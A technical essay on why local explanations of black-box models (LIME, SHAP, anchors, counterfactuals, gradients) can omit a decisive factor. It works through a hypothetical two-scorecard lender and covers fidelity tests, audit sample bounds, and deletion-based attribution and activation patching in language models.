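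This test is worth running because it takes only one query, but the lender's surrogate would pass it because x1 + x2 is exactly −0.9 at the applicant's own values.

### Stability across repeated runs

The energy study measures stability by running LIME ten times on the same case with different random seeds:

stability = 1 − average of ‖wₖ − w̄‖ / ‖w̄‖

wₖ is the list of coefficients from run k, w̄ is the average list, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. A score of 1 means that every run gave the same coefficients.

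The lender's stability score is 1 at a noise of 0.1. At 0.3, the number of samples that cross the switch varies from run to run, so the coefficient of x6, which averages 0.08, typically moves by about 0.02, a quarter of its value. The stability score is still about 0.98, because the large, steady coefficients of x1 and x2 dominate it. An analyst who looked at each coefficient separately would at least notice that the coefficient of x6 varied unusually widely.

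Instability can therefore be a clue to an omitted factor. In the energy study, LIME's explanations of a neural network varied more for cases near the boundaries between building types, as one would expect if the network treats the types differently. Widening or moving the neighbourhood until the explanations become stable might remove this evidence.

Another kind of stability check varies the input. Max-sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey list among the standard measures, is the largest change in the explanation over all inputs within a chosen radius. They illustrate it with a radius of 0.02 for an image classifier. At that radius, the refused applicant's explanation doesn't change. A radius above 0.8 would include people on the other scorecard, whose explanations list x3 and x4 instead of x1 and x2.

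Some checks deliberately remove the informative samples. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues, 2025) covers a neural network that predicts frost damage in Poland. Only about 1 per cent of the records are frost events. To test an explanation, the researchers create altered versions of a case, discard those that the network puts in a different class, and compare the explanations of the rest. The four methods they tried averaged between 77 and 98 per cent on this test for frost events.

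The filter is reasonable for checking that similar decisions get similar explanations, but it would be a poor way to look for switches. If we sampled around the refused applicant with a noise of 0.8 and kept only the refusals, we would discard about 87 per cent of the samples beyond the switch and only 21 per cent of the others.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. In Burger's third experiment, a random forest made predictions from six features of the Adult data. For each of 250 people, Burger drew 1,500 samples from the 150 most similar records and fitted a surrogate with LIME's procedure. Burger then shuffled some or all of the columns, which keeps each feature's values but breaks the relationships between features, and fitted the surrogate again.

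| Sampling | Top feature changed | Squared disagreement on similar real people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original records | – | 0.0064 |
| Redrawn from the same records | 8.0% | 0.0064 |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 16.4% | 0.0064 |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 17.6% | 0.0066 |
| All columns shuffled | 20.4% | 0.0066 |
| LIME's own sampling | 90.0% | 0.0172 |

Shuffling changed the top feature in 16 to 20 per cent of cases with almost no change in fidelity, so an analyst couldn't have used the fidelity score to choose between the rankings. Redrawing the samples alone changed the top feature in 8 per cent of cases, so the broken relationships don't account for all of the effect. LIME's own sampling made a much bigger difference. It draws from the whole training set instead of similar records, so its samples differ in spread, population and realism, and the comparison doesn't isolate the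 effect of any one of these.

### Deletion tests

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two forms that DeYoung and colleagues developed for text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after deleting the top-ranked words. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting all the other words instead, so a small value is good.

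In tabular data, the analyst has to replace a removed value with another. Suppose the test uses the population average, which is 0 for each of the lender's features. Replacing x1 and x2 with their averages moves the refused applicant's score from −0.9 to 0. This large change shows that the listed features matter, so the explanation passes, but the change is no evidence that the list is complete.

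Some analysts keep removing features until none remain and plot the output as a curve. The explanation gives x3, x4, x5 and x6 the same coefficient, so their order is arbitrary. If the software removes them from left to right, x3 and x4 are already 0 when removing x6 switches the model to the second scorecard, so the score stays at 0 throughout and the curve doesn't reveal the switch. If it removes x6 first, the score jumps to 1.3 and the switch is visible.

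Even a revealing curve can be hard to interpret. *MCIR* (2026) notes that the remaining correlated variables may compensate for the ones removed, and that the curves alone don't show why methods differ. Redundant features, such as the guarantor and the collateral, may also compensate for each other.

Sufficiency is better suited to finding omissions because it alters the features that the explanation left out. Keeping the applicant's x1 and x2 and setting the rest to 0 gives a score of 0 instead of −0.9, so the two listed features weren't enough. But the check detects the omission only if the replacement for x6 is 0 or higher. If the average x6 were −0.05, the altered applicant would stay on the first scorecard with a score of −0.9, and the explanation would be rated fully sufficient.

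*OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, includes a similar pair of measures. One alters the top-ranked features and records the change in the prediction. The other, called PGU (prediction gap on unimportant feature perturbation), alters the remaining features. PGU could in principle expose a wrongly dismissed feature, but the toolkit adds only a small amount of noise to the input. The refused applicant's score changes on average by 0 at a noise level of 0.1, by 0.01 at 0.3, and by 0.35 at 0.8.

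Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that measures like these share the assumptions of the explanation methods they test. They propose checking how well the top-ranked features predict the model's outputs on real data. In the lender's evenly spread population, 25 per cent of people who share the applicant's x1 and x2 values are approved, but none of those who also have a negative x6 are. This check can find the omission if it uses the 25 per cent approval rate. If it tests only whether the most common outcome matches the applicant's, the incomplete list passes again, because most people with those x1 and x2 values are refused.

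Different checks can also rank explanations differently. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change. At a noise of 0.1, it is 0 for the explanation that lists x1 and x2, and at least 0.02 for one that lists only x6. A deletion test that replaces values with 0 ranks x6 higher, because removing x6 changes the score by 2.2 instead of 0.9. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings. They trace such conflicts to three choices: which comparisons to make, what counts as a good result in each, and how to combine the results. For an omitted switch, the choice of comparisons is decisive.

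### Unrealistic samples

Wider samples often include cases that can't occur, so testing on them is an imperfect remedy. Burger's second experiment measured how often this happens. It took 250 people from the Adult data and added normally distributed noise to five numerical features, including age, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses.

About 73 per cent of the samples broke a physical constraint, usually because they had a negative capital gain or loss. Most people have zero for both, and noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three quarters of the samples. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better (73.2 per cent, against 72.9 for independent noise).

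The figure depends heavily on the choice of features. With LIME's own sampling and six features that didn't include capital gains or losses, only 0.2 per cent of samples broke a physical constraint, although 5 per cent fell outside the range of the training data.

Samples can also be possible but very unusual. In data on breast tumours, radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. Adding noise to each independently produced unusual combinations 66 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for noise that kept the correlation. For radius and texture, which are weakly correlated, both kinds of noise produced unusual combinations about 7 per cent of the time.

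Unrealistic samples affect both fidelity scores and deletion tests. A surrogate may get a good score mainly for imitating the black box on people who couldn't exist. In a deletion test, the output may change because the altered input is strange, not because the removed feature was important. Sarpong and Commey describe a remedy from Hooker and colleagues, who remove the top-ranked features from the data and train a new model on what is left. This avoids showing a model inputs unlike its training data, but the new model isn't the one that made the decision, and it may have learned to do without the missing features.

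Sampling from real records avoids impossible inputs but can still miss the switch between scorecards. When Burger drew samples from the 150 most similar people, none of the samples broke a physical constraint. But if the lender had 50,000 applicants spread evenly over the six features, the 150 most similar to the refused applicant would all be on the first scorecard, and the sample would miss the switch as completely as a noise of 0.1 does. Burger accepts that an analyst may have good reason to test unusual or hypothetical inputs, provided the report states this purpose.

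### What a more informative report would include

Published checklists already include some of the missing information. Yao and colleagues ask for the definition of the neighbourhood, the sampling parameters, the local R² and the variation across random seeds. Sarpong and Commey ask for the distribution of altered inputs and at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability. Their sample report on a credit-risk model gives an infidelity of 0.012 at a noise of 0.1. The lender's explanation would have an infidelity of 0, so a report could meet the faithfulness requirement without revealing the switch.

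The software could state the sampled range of each feature with no extra work, because it already has the samples. Filling in the last column of the next table takes more work, because someone has to query the black box outside that range. That column assumes the applicant's x5 is 0.

| Feature | Coefficient | Range sampled | Range in which the explanation holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | 1.00 | −0.87 to −0.13 | −1 to 1 |
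| x5 | 0.00 | −0.37 to 0.37 | −1 to 1 |
| x6 | 0.00 | −1.17 to −0.43 | −1 to just below 0 |

The third column warns readers that nobody tried a positive x6. The fourth separates the two meanings of a zero.

A report can also give fidelity by distance instead of a single average. Burger recommends testing on new samples both near the explained input and across the whole neighbourhood. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) proposes that users examine surrogates over a range of localities, from a single input to the whole data set, rather than assume that one level is right. For a switch, distance along each feature is more informative than overall distance. When only x6 changes, the refused applicant's explanation has no error up to a distance of 0.8, then a squared error of at least 4.8 once x6 reaches 0. Samples at an overall distance of 1, by contrast, include people on both scorecards.

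Two methods search for the limits automatically. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) use only queries to the black box to look for the largest cube around the input in which an explanation keeps a chosen level of fidelity with high probability. For the refused applicant, the cube would extend about 0.8 in every direction, but that number wouldn't identify x6 as the feature that kept it from extending further.

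*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) describes a method for finding a box, with separate limits for each feature, in which the surrogate is accurate across at least a required share of the volume, such as 99 per cent. Its experiments show that such a box can expose a feature wrongly labelled unimportant, because the explanation stops working when that feature changes. The lender's box could span the full range of x5 but would have to end near x6 = 0. That limit would show where the explanation fails, but not whether crossing it helps or hurts the applicant.

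## Can someone who sees only explanations discover what is missing?

The searches for trust regions and guarantee regions work only for someone who can query the black box. A refused applicant usually gets one decision and one explanation. Applicants can compare their decisions and explanations, and an auditor may collect thousands, but often none of them can test the model on a different input. An omitted factor is then very hard to detect, because the same explanations fit many possible models, including some in which the factor decides the outcome and some in which it has no effect.

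Suppose the two-scorecard lender gives the refused applicant the score, −0.9, and its slopes, which are 1 for x1 and x2 and 0 for everything else. Any of these three lenders would have produced the same numbers:

| Score if x6 is below 0 | Score if x6 is 0 or above | Applicant's score after raising x6 to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 + x2 | x3 + x4 | 1.3 |
| x1 + x2 | x3 + x4 − 1.1 | 0.2 |
| x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | −0.9 |

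Two of these lenders would approve the applicant once x6 reached 0, and the third does not use x6. The explanation gives no evidence for one lender over another.

### When does an explanation rule anything out?

In a revision dated 30 November 2026, Günther and colleagues turn this comparison into a general test. Let f be the real model, x₀ the explained input, and F the set of all models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction and the explanation each narrow that set:

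F_predict = the models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = the models g in F_predict for which the explanation of f at x₀ is also correct

An explanation that only repeats the prediction leaves F_explain equal to F_predict, so the user learns nothing from it. But a smaller F_explain isn't enough to make an explanation useful. For example, a decision tree's output is flat between its cuts, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient excludes trees with a cut exactly through x₀, but moving such a cut slightly gives a tree that is compatible with the explanation and produces the same output for nearly everyone.

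Günther and colleagues therefore look at predictions for other people, using a random sample of n inputs. The explanation is informative if, with probability above zero, some model in F_predict gives the sample a list of outputs that no model in F_explain can reproduce. If it is uninformative, every list of outputs that was possible before the explanation is still possible afterwards, whatever finite sample the user draws.

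The answer depends on what the user already knows. If F contains only linear models, the score and the slopes given by the gradient determine the model completely, so no explanation could be more informative than the gradient. If the user already knew all the slopes, the gradient would add nothing.

### Keeping the slope and changing everything else

Gradients provably fail this test for flexible models. Suppose the user knows only that the model is differentiable, meaning it has a slope everywhere. Take any finite sample of inputs other than x₀, and any model g that agrees with f at x₀.

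1. Draw a ball around x₀ small enough to contain none of the sampled inputs.
2. Inside a ball of half that radius, replace g with f.
3. Outside the larger ball, leave g unchanged.
4. Join the two smoothly in between.

The new model matches f's value and slope at x₀ and g's output at every sampled input. Since g was arbitrary, the gradient at x₀ doesn't rule out any pattern of outputs on the sample.

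Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't help, because a small ripple can produce the required slope. If g is flat at x = 0 but the explanation reports a slope of 0.5 there, we can add sin(500x)/1000 near that point. The ripple has the right slope at 0 but never changes the output by more than 0.001.

A limit on how fast the slope can change does help. If β is that limit, any compatible model h satisfies

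|h(y) − h(x₀) − slope · (y − x₀)| ≤ (β/2) · ‖y − x₀‖²

If the applicant knew that β was at most 1, a zero slope for x6 would guarantee that raising x6 by 0.8, with the other features fixed, could change the score by at most 0.32. That isn't enough to reverse a score of −0.9, so the applicant would have good reason to ignore x6. The two-scorecard lender can't honestly offer this guarantee, because its score jumps by 2.2 at that point.

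The limit needn't cover the whole model. Günther and colleagues also prove that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius within which the slope changes slowly, although the guarantee holds only within that radius.

### The results for four kinds of explanation

The results are similar for SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals. The table summarises the theorems, which assume that the explanation is computed exactly and that the data have a positive density, meaning there are no gaps and no single value is shared by many people.

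| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | differentiable functions, even with limited steepness; all polynomials | functions with limited steepness whose slope changes at a limited rate; polynomials of limited degree with limited coefficients |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
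| Anchor with precision 1 | – | trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | trees of limited depth; functions of limited steepness, if the counterfactual's score is reported |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The SHAP result holds even though SHAP uses data from everywhere, because the hybrids it feeds to the model always keep some of the applicant's own values. Apart from the average output, SHAP therefore depends only on the model's outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If every feature is continuous, a randomly chosen other person shares none. A deep enough tree can put a tiny leaf around each such person, assign it any output, and offset the change in the average elsewhere, all without changing the SHAP explanation.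 This goes further than the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which concerned questions about a model's behaviour near the explained input.

Limiting the tree's depth removes that freedom, because a tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. Once a sample has used them all, the tree can no longer match an arbitrary set of SHAP values.

Perfect anchors and nearest counterfactuals are informative even for very flexible models because each guarantees that the decision is the same throughout a region. Ordinary software does not provide this guarantee, because it searches for counterfactuals heuristically and usually accepts anchors with a precision of 0.95.

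That difference can decide whether an anchor mentions the switch. The rule "x1 and x2 are both at most 0" describes the refused applicant. In the evenly spread population its precision is 75 per cent, because half the people it covers are on the other scorecard and half of those are approved. Adding "x6 is below 0" raises the precision to 100 per cent. Every perfect anchor for this applicant must cap x6 at 0 or lower, since otherwise it would cover people with the applicant's high x3 and x4 whom the lender approves. But if only 5 per cent of the population had x6 at 0 or above, the rule without x6 would have a precision of 97.5 per cent. It would pass the usual threshold, and the applicant would see an anchor that doesn't mention the switch.

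### Informative is not the same as complete

An explanation can pass this test and still omit the factor that matters. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative for piecewise linear models whose regions the user already knows. Suppose the applicant knows that the lender uses one linear formula for x6 below 0 and another for x6 at 0 or above, but knows neither formula. The score and slopes reveal the full formula applied to the applicant, x1 + x2, but nothing about the other one. The nearest counterfactual doesn't reveal it either, because it guarantees only that the lender would refuse everyone within a distance of 0.64 of the applicant, and the switch between formulas is 0.8 away.

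Conversely, an uninformative explanation can be valuable to one person. Suppose a heuristic search returns the applicant's own record with x6 changed to 0, which the lender would approve. For a flexible class of models, this counterfactual counts as uninformative because it fixes the decision at only one point, which a random sample will almost never include. An applicant who could reach exactly that point would still be glad to know about it, but would have no assurance of approval if their x3 had changed slightly by then.

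The test also counts only what the user can exclude with certainty, regardless of how plausible the remaining models are. Someone who thinks that lenders tend to use a few simple scorecards can reasonably favour the three lenders in the first table over a function with microscopic ripples. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful as heuristics, for instance in debugging, and describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. They object to relying on explanations in high-stakes settings where nobody has told the recipient how simple the model is. These results hold for explanations given in good faith, though a model's owner can also mislead recipients on purpose.

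### Contesting a refusal

An applicant may want to overturn the decision rather than understand the model. To contest it, they have to show that it was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes this from recourse, in which the applicant accepts the decision as correct and looks for a way to change their situation.

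Explanations can help a little when they clash with common sense. In one of the paper's examples, LIME's explanation implies that asking for a larger loan would improve the chance of approval, which most people would find backwards. This suggests that the model's estimates are wrong somewhere near the applicant, but the applicant's own refusal may still have been correct. If a counterfactual shows that an almost identical person would have been approved, for example, the error could be in that approval.

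Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they consider strong enough to overturn a decision: equally well-supported models that disagree about the person, incorrect data about the person, and relevant facts that the model left out. Incorrect data is harder to notice when the explanation omits the switch. Suppose the applicant's true x6 is 0.2, but a clerical error changed it to −0.8. With the correct value, the lender would have used the other scorecard and approved the loan. But the explanation gives x6 a weight of zero, so an applicant who checks only the features that seem to matter, x1 and x2, will find nothing wrong.

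### Pooling explanations

Applicants who compare their explanations can discover more, at least with a lender this simple. People on the other scorecard get slopes of 1 for x3 and x4 and 0 for the rest. If 5 per cent of applicants have x6 at 0 or above, a group of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it does, sorting the group by x6 would show roughly where the slopes change. With 99 applicants spread evenly over the range of x6, the gap between the nearest people on either side of the change would average about 0.04.

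The group's conclusion depends on assuming that the lender has only a few formulas. Günther and colleagues show that, without such an assumption, their negative results extend to any finite number of explanations. The ball construction still works, because one can draw a separate small ball around each explained person. For anchors, the extension requires that the rules don't overlap, since two imperfect anchors may combine into a perfect one. The researchers leave open whether many explanations could make some models very unlikely without excluding them.

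Researchers often average each feature's absolute SHAP values across cases and discard features with a low average. This works well for the two-scorecard lender. In the evenly spread population, the average is 0.25 for each of x1 to x4, 0.23 for x6 and 0 for x5. It even works for the lender that deducts 1.1 points from the second scorecard. There, the refused applicant's SHAP value for x6 was exactly zero because of a cancellation specific to that applicant, but x6 averages 0.55 across the whole population, the highest of any feature.

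The lender's features are independent, but real features seldom are. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example with two features in which all the data lie on a ring. The output clearly varies with the first feature, but that feature's SHAP value is zero for every point on the ring. This happens because SHAP also evaluates combinations of values that lie off the ring, and the outputs there cancel the effect.

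To fix this, they shuffle each column of the data separately, which produces records with every combination of values, and compute SHAP for those records. They prove that a feature whose SHAP value is zero across all such combinations has no effect on any of them, and that a small average justifies dropping the feature. But someone has to run the model on the shuffled records, which describe people who never applied, and a group that holds only its members' own explanations can't do this.

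### How many explanations does an auditor need?

Even checking that the explanations are accurate may take more data than an auditor can get. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study an auditor who receives a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, and can't choose whom to ask about. They treat each explanation as a region Rₓ around the person x, together with a simple rule gₓ that is supposed to match the model there. An anchor fits this description directly. So does a gradient, if we read it as a linear rule inside a small ball, and LIME is similar. Two numbers describe each explanation:

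local mass = the probability that a random person falls inside Rₓ

local loss = the probability that gₓ and the model disagree about a random person inside Rₓ

The auditor sets an acceptable error γ, say 10 per cent, and tries to estimate what share of explanations have a local loss of at least γ. To do this, the auditor can set aside some explanations for checking, find the other sampled people who fall inside each one's region, and count how often the rule gets them wrong. This works only if every region contains enough people.

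Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, a sample of the following size is sufficient:

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

λ is the smallest local mass of any explanation, ε₁ is the tolerance around the threshold γ, and ε₂ is the allowed error in the estimated share. Suppose every region covers at least 1 per cent of the population, γ is 10 per cent, both tolerances are 0.1, and the auditor wants to be right 95 per cent of the time. With the constants in the proof, the procedure then requires about 52,000 people inside each region and a total sample of about 108 million. The formula has to cover every model and every set of explanations, so a particular audit might need far fewer.

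There is also a lower bound. If ε is the larger of the two tolerances and is below 1/48, and γ is below 1/3, then for any auditor there is a model and a set of explanations on which the auditor fails at least a third of the time, unless the sample is larger than

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. For small ε the exponent is close to 1, so halving the local mass roughly doubles the data needed. The result holds even for anchors with the simplest possible rule, "everyone in this box gets the same decision". It also assumes that λ is smaller than ε₂², which is realistic when there are many features.

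With only one test case per region, an auditor can't distinguish between two companies whose explanations have the same average error rate. Suppose every explanation at one company is wrong about 10 per cent of the people in its region, while at another company half the explanations are never wrong and half are wrong about 20 per cent. If the auditor's threshold is 15 per cent, none of the first company's explanations are unacceptable and half of the second's are, but the auditor sees a disagreement rate of 10 per cent at both. Two cases per region begin to separate the companies, because the explanation will be wrong about both cases in 1 per cent of regions at the first company and 2 per cent at the second. The proof uses longer lists of error rates, chosen so that the number of cases the auditor needs in the same region grows in proportion to 1/ε.

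### Regions that contain almost nobody

Local mass can be extraordinarily small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a data set that lies on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with a third of the data on each. The model puts the inner and outer spheres in one class and the middle sphere in the other. Now explain a point on the outer sphere with a linear rule inside a ball. If the ball is large, the spheres curve too much for a flat boundary to separate them. If it is small enough for the rule to work, it contains hardly any data. For any such explanation, they prove that either

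local loss ≥ 1/6, or local mass ≤ 3^(1 − d)

The proof assumes at least five dimensions. With d = 20, the second limit is 3⁻¹⁹, or about one data point in 1.2 billion. At that rate, an auditor with a million records would almost certainly find nobody else in the region to compare with the person whose decision needed explaining.

The example is extreme, though. In 20 dimensions, the proof places the outer sphere less than a millionth of a radius beyond the middle one, and the inner sphere closer still. Few real measurements are that precise, and few real models would separate such data. The theorem shows that accurate linear explanations can be impossible to audit, but not how often this happens in practice. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think anchors can be auditable on tables with few features, but they are more pessimistic about images, where an explanation often applies to little beyond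 the image it describes.

SHAP falls outside this framework altogether, because a list of SHAP values doesn't specify a region or a rule that an auditor could test.

### What a passed audit leaves out

Even with unlimited data, this audit couldn't find the lender's switch. The refused applicant's explanation amounts to the rule "approve if x1 + x2 is above 0". The table shows its local mass and local loss for three choices of region, all with x5 = 0 and the evenly spread population.

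| Region | Local mass | Local loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The range sampled with a noise of 0.1 | 0.18% | 0% |
| Everyone with x6 below 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 25% |

The small region would provide about 18 of every 10,000 applicants for testing, and the rule would be right about all of them. Enlarging the region to half the population makes the audit much easier but doesn't change the result. The rule is wrong about half the people beyond the switch, but the audit counts those people only if the explanation is meant to cover them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat a successful audit as a minimum requirement for trust, and conclude that auditors should have more access to the model.

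### An auditor who can choose the questions

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who can submit any input, gets truthful answers, and knows the model's type. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a particular feature, meaning that changing this feature alone would alter the decision for at least one input.

For a linear model, one query is enough to tell whether the model uses a feature, provided the explanation is the nearest counterfactual. That counterfactual changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so a feature has a weight of zero exactly when its value stays the same. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used the path of tests that led to the decision as the explanation. If the feature isn't on the path, the auditor changes a value in the input so that it follows another branch. On three data sets, with trees of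 between 119 and 4,196 nodes, this took between 2 and 54 queries on average, compared with between 9 and 905 for testing random pairs of inputs that differed only in the chosen feature.

A decision path would expose the lender's switch immediately, since the lender must test x6 before calculating a score. The counterfactual method would mislead an auditor who mistook the lender for a single linear model. The approved case nearest to the refused applicant has the same x6 value, so the auditor would conclude after one query that x6 has no effect.

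*Audit Me If You Can* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, tracks all the surrogate models whose scores stay within a set tolerance of the black box's on every example queried so far. Each new query can rule out some of these models, which narrows the range of possible answers to the auditor's question. This set plays the same role as F_explain, except that the auditor can choose queries to shrink it. The surrogates all come from one chosen family of models, so the conclusions again depend on that choice.

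Testing random pairs requires no such assumption. If the auditor draws applicants from an even spread and submits them in pairs that are identical except for x6, the two applicants in a pair are scored on different scorecards half the time, and those scorecards produce different decisions half the time. A quarter of the pairs therefore reveal the switch, and the chance that none of ten pairs reveals it is about 6 per cent. Applicants who pool their own decisions can't run this test, because they are very unlikely to find two people who differ in x6 and match on everything else.

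## Does the same failure occur in language models?

Language models are prone to the same failure. A tool that tests a passage of the input by deleting it can give the passage no weight even when it determines the answer. Similarly, a part inside the model that matters a great deal can seem to do nothing when researchers alter it. Most of these cases involve plateaus, switches and redundancy, as in tabular models. The exception is compensation, in which the rest of the model changes its behaviour after researchers remove a part.

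### Neighbourhoods in text

A language model continues a text, the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To explain a response, a tool usually deletes or masks pieces of the prompt and checks how the response changes. *SPEX* (2025), which describes a search for influential combinations of words, uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" turns the praise into criticism. Each of the six words can be kept or masked, so the neighbourhood contains 2⁶ = 64 versions of the sentence. Longer prompts are divided into larger pieces. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses lines of instructions, the user's question and retrieved passages.

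The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one piece at a time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score of piece i as

sᵢ = log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without piece i)

where p is the probability of the original response. A prompt with n pieces needs n extra runs. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, show that if the model's output is stable enough, in a sense they define, the number of runs can depend on the required accuracy instead of on n. This makes leave-one-out cheaper, but it still measures only single deletions.

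Suppose a bank writes the two-scorecard lender's rules into a prompt with ten pieces: the two scorecards, the approval threshold, the refused applicant's six values, and an extra rule, "add 2 points for returning customers". The prompt does not include whether the applicant is a returning customer. If the model follows the rules exactly, the score is −0.9 and the response is "refuse". Deleting the extra rule has no effect in any of the 1,024 versions of the prompt made by keeping or deleting each piece, because none of them identifies the applicant as a returning customer. Adding that the applicant is a returning customer would raise the score to 1.1 and reverse the decision.

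Like LIME's word deletions, this method can't show the effect of text that isn't in the prompt. It can reveal rules about missing information, though, because deleting a piece of the prompt can trigger them.

Deletion can also reveal a factor that small numerical changes miss. Changing x6 from −0.8 to −0.7 has no effect, but deleting the line that gives x6 removes the information about which scorecard applies. If the prompt gives x6 twice, in an application form and in a credit report, deleting one copy at a time can understate its influence because the copies are redundant, like the guarantor and the collateral. For example, the probability of "refuse" might be 0.98 with both copies, 0.97 with one and 0.50 with neither. Each copy then gets a score of log(0.98/0.97) = 0.01, while deleting both lowers the log-probability by 0.67.

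### Deleting passages one at a time and together

In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) measured how often this happens with questions that draw on more than one article. A keyword search retrieved five passages for each question, and the model Qwen-3 8B answered from them. For 51 questions, at least two of the five passages supported the answer. For each of these questions, Jain and Vedam deleted two supporting passages separately and then together, and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

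| Deleted passages | Mean fall in F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Supporting passage 1 | 0.205 |
| Supporting passage 2 | 0.186 |
| Both | 0.493 |

In seven of the 51 cases, neither deletion did harm alone, but the two together did. One question was about a book series. The model named the right series when it had at least one of two articles, and a different series when it had neither.

The averages in the table make the interaction look stronger than it was. Deleting both passages lowered F1 by an average of only 0.046 more than the worse of the two single deletions, so the worse single deletion must already have lowered it by about 0.45. The averages for the single deletions are much lower mainly because the passage that mattered was sometimes the first and sometimes the second. In about four out of five questions, deleting both passages did no more harm than the worse single deletion, so leave-one-out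 would usually have found an important passage.

Exact copies are a harder case. In a test with 200 questions, deleting one passage from the prompt cut the share of correct answers from 58.5 to 28.5 per cent. Where possible, the deleted passage was one that the model had cited and that supported the answer. Adding a second copy of the passage to the original prompt left the share at 58.5 per cent. Deleting that copy would restore the original prompt, so leave-one-out would give it an average effect of zero on correctness, although the model needs the passage as much as before. The same problem arises in teams of language models. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that if every member has a clone, removing any one member leaves its clone to do the same job.

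A model may also have learned the answer in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion can separate claims that depend on retrieved text from claims that come from the model's training. It measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other, so 0.5 is chance. Across six models, leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667, and deleting all the retrieved text scored between 0.619 and 0.751. On one model, ContextCite, which fits a sparse surrogate to 64 random deletions much as LIME does, scored 0.507, and leave-one-out scored 0.541. Deleting all the retrieved text works better because it removes all the copies at once, but no deletion from a prompt can remove what the model learned in training.

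Redundancy can therefore lead to a false conclusion about where an answer came from. One rule in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* is to attribute a response to the model's own knowledge if no single deletion from the prompt makes the response less likely. If the prompt contains the decisive passage twice, applying this rule could lead to the wrong conclusion that the model never used it.

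Testing random combinations of deletions avoids part of the problem, as it did for LIME. *SPEX* estimates the effects of combinations and keeps the search manageable by assuming that only a few of them matter. *ProxySPEX* (2025) needs fewer runs because it also assumes that when a large combination has an effect, the smaller combinations within it usually do too. This assumption holds for duplicate passages, but it would fail for a set of passages that matters only when all of them are present.

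### Changing values inside the model

Researchers with access to the model itself can alter its internal values instead of its prompt. A language model passes each token through a series of layers. Each layer contains a small feed-forward network and attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another. Both add their outputs to a running total. The model uses the final total to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

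Activation patching measures what one of these components contributes:

1. Run the model on a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest, and record the output.
2. Run it on a reference prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name, and record the component's value there.
3. Run the original prompt again, but swap in the component's value from the reference prompt and let the rest of the model recompute.
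4. Take the change in the output as the component's effect.

The two values may be far apart, so activation patching can cross a plateau or a switch. But it needs a separate run for every component, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions in one 70-billion-parameter model reading a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching replaces the extra runs with an estimate:

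estimated effect = (reference value − original value) × slope of the output at the original value

Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation give this estimate for every component at once. The estimate is a gradient explanation applied to internal values, so it fails in the same cases as other gradient explanations.

### An attention head as a switch

An attention head compares the current position with each earlier one and gives each a score. A function called the softmax converts these scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two positions, the weight of the first depends on the gap g between the scores:

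a = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ), with slope a(1 − a)

At a gap of 10, the weight is 0.99995 and the slope is 0.000045. If patching lowers the gap by 20, to −10, the weight drops to nearly 0. The gradient predicts a fall of 20 × 0.000045 = 0.0009, which is about 1,100 times too small.

Such a head could act as the two-scorecard lender's switch. Suppose the first position holds the refused applicant's score on the first scorecard, −0.9, and the second position holds the applicant's score on the second scorecard, 1.3. The head's output is then −0.9a + 1.3(1 − a). Patching moves the output from −0.9 to 1.3, a change of 2.2, but the gradient-based estimate of that change is 0.002.

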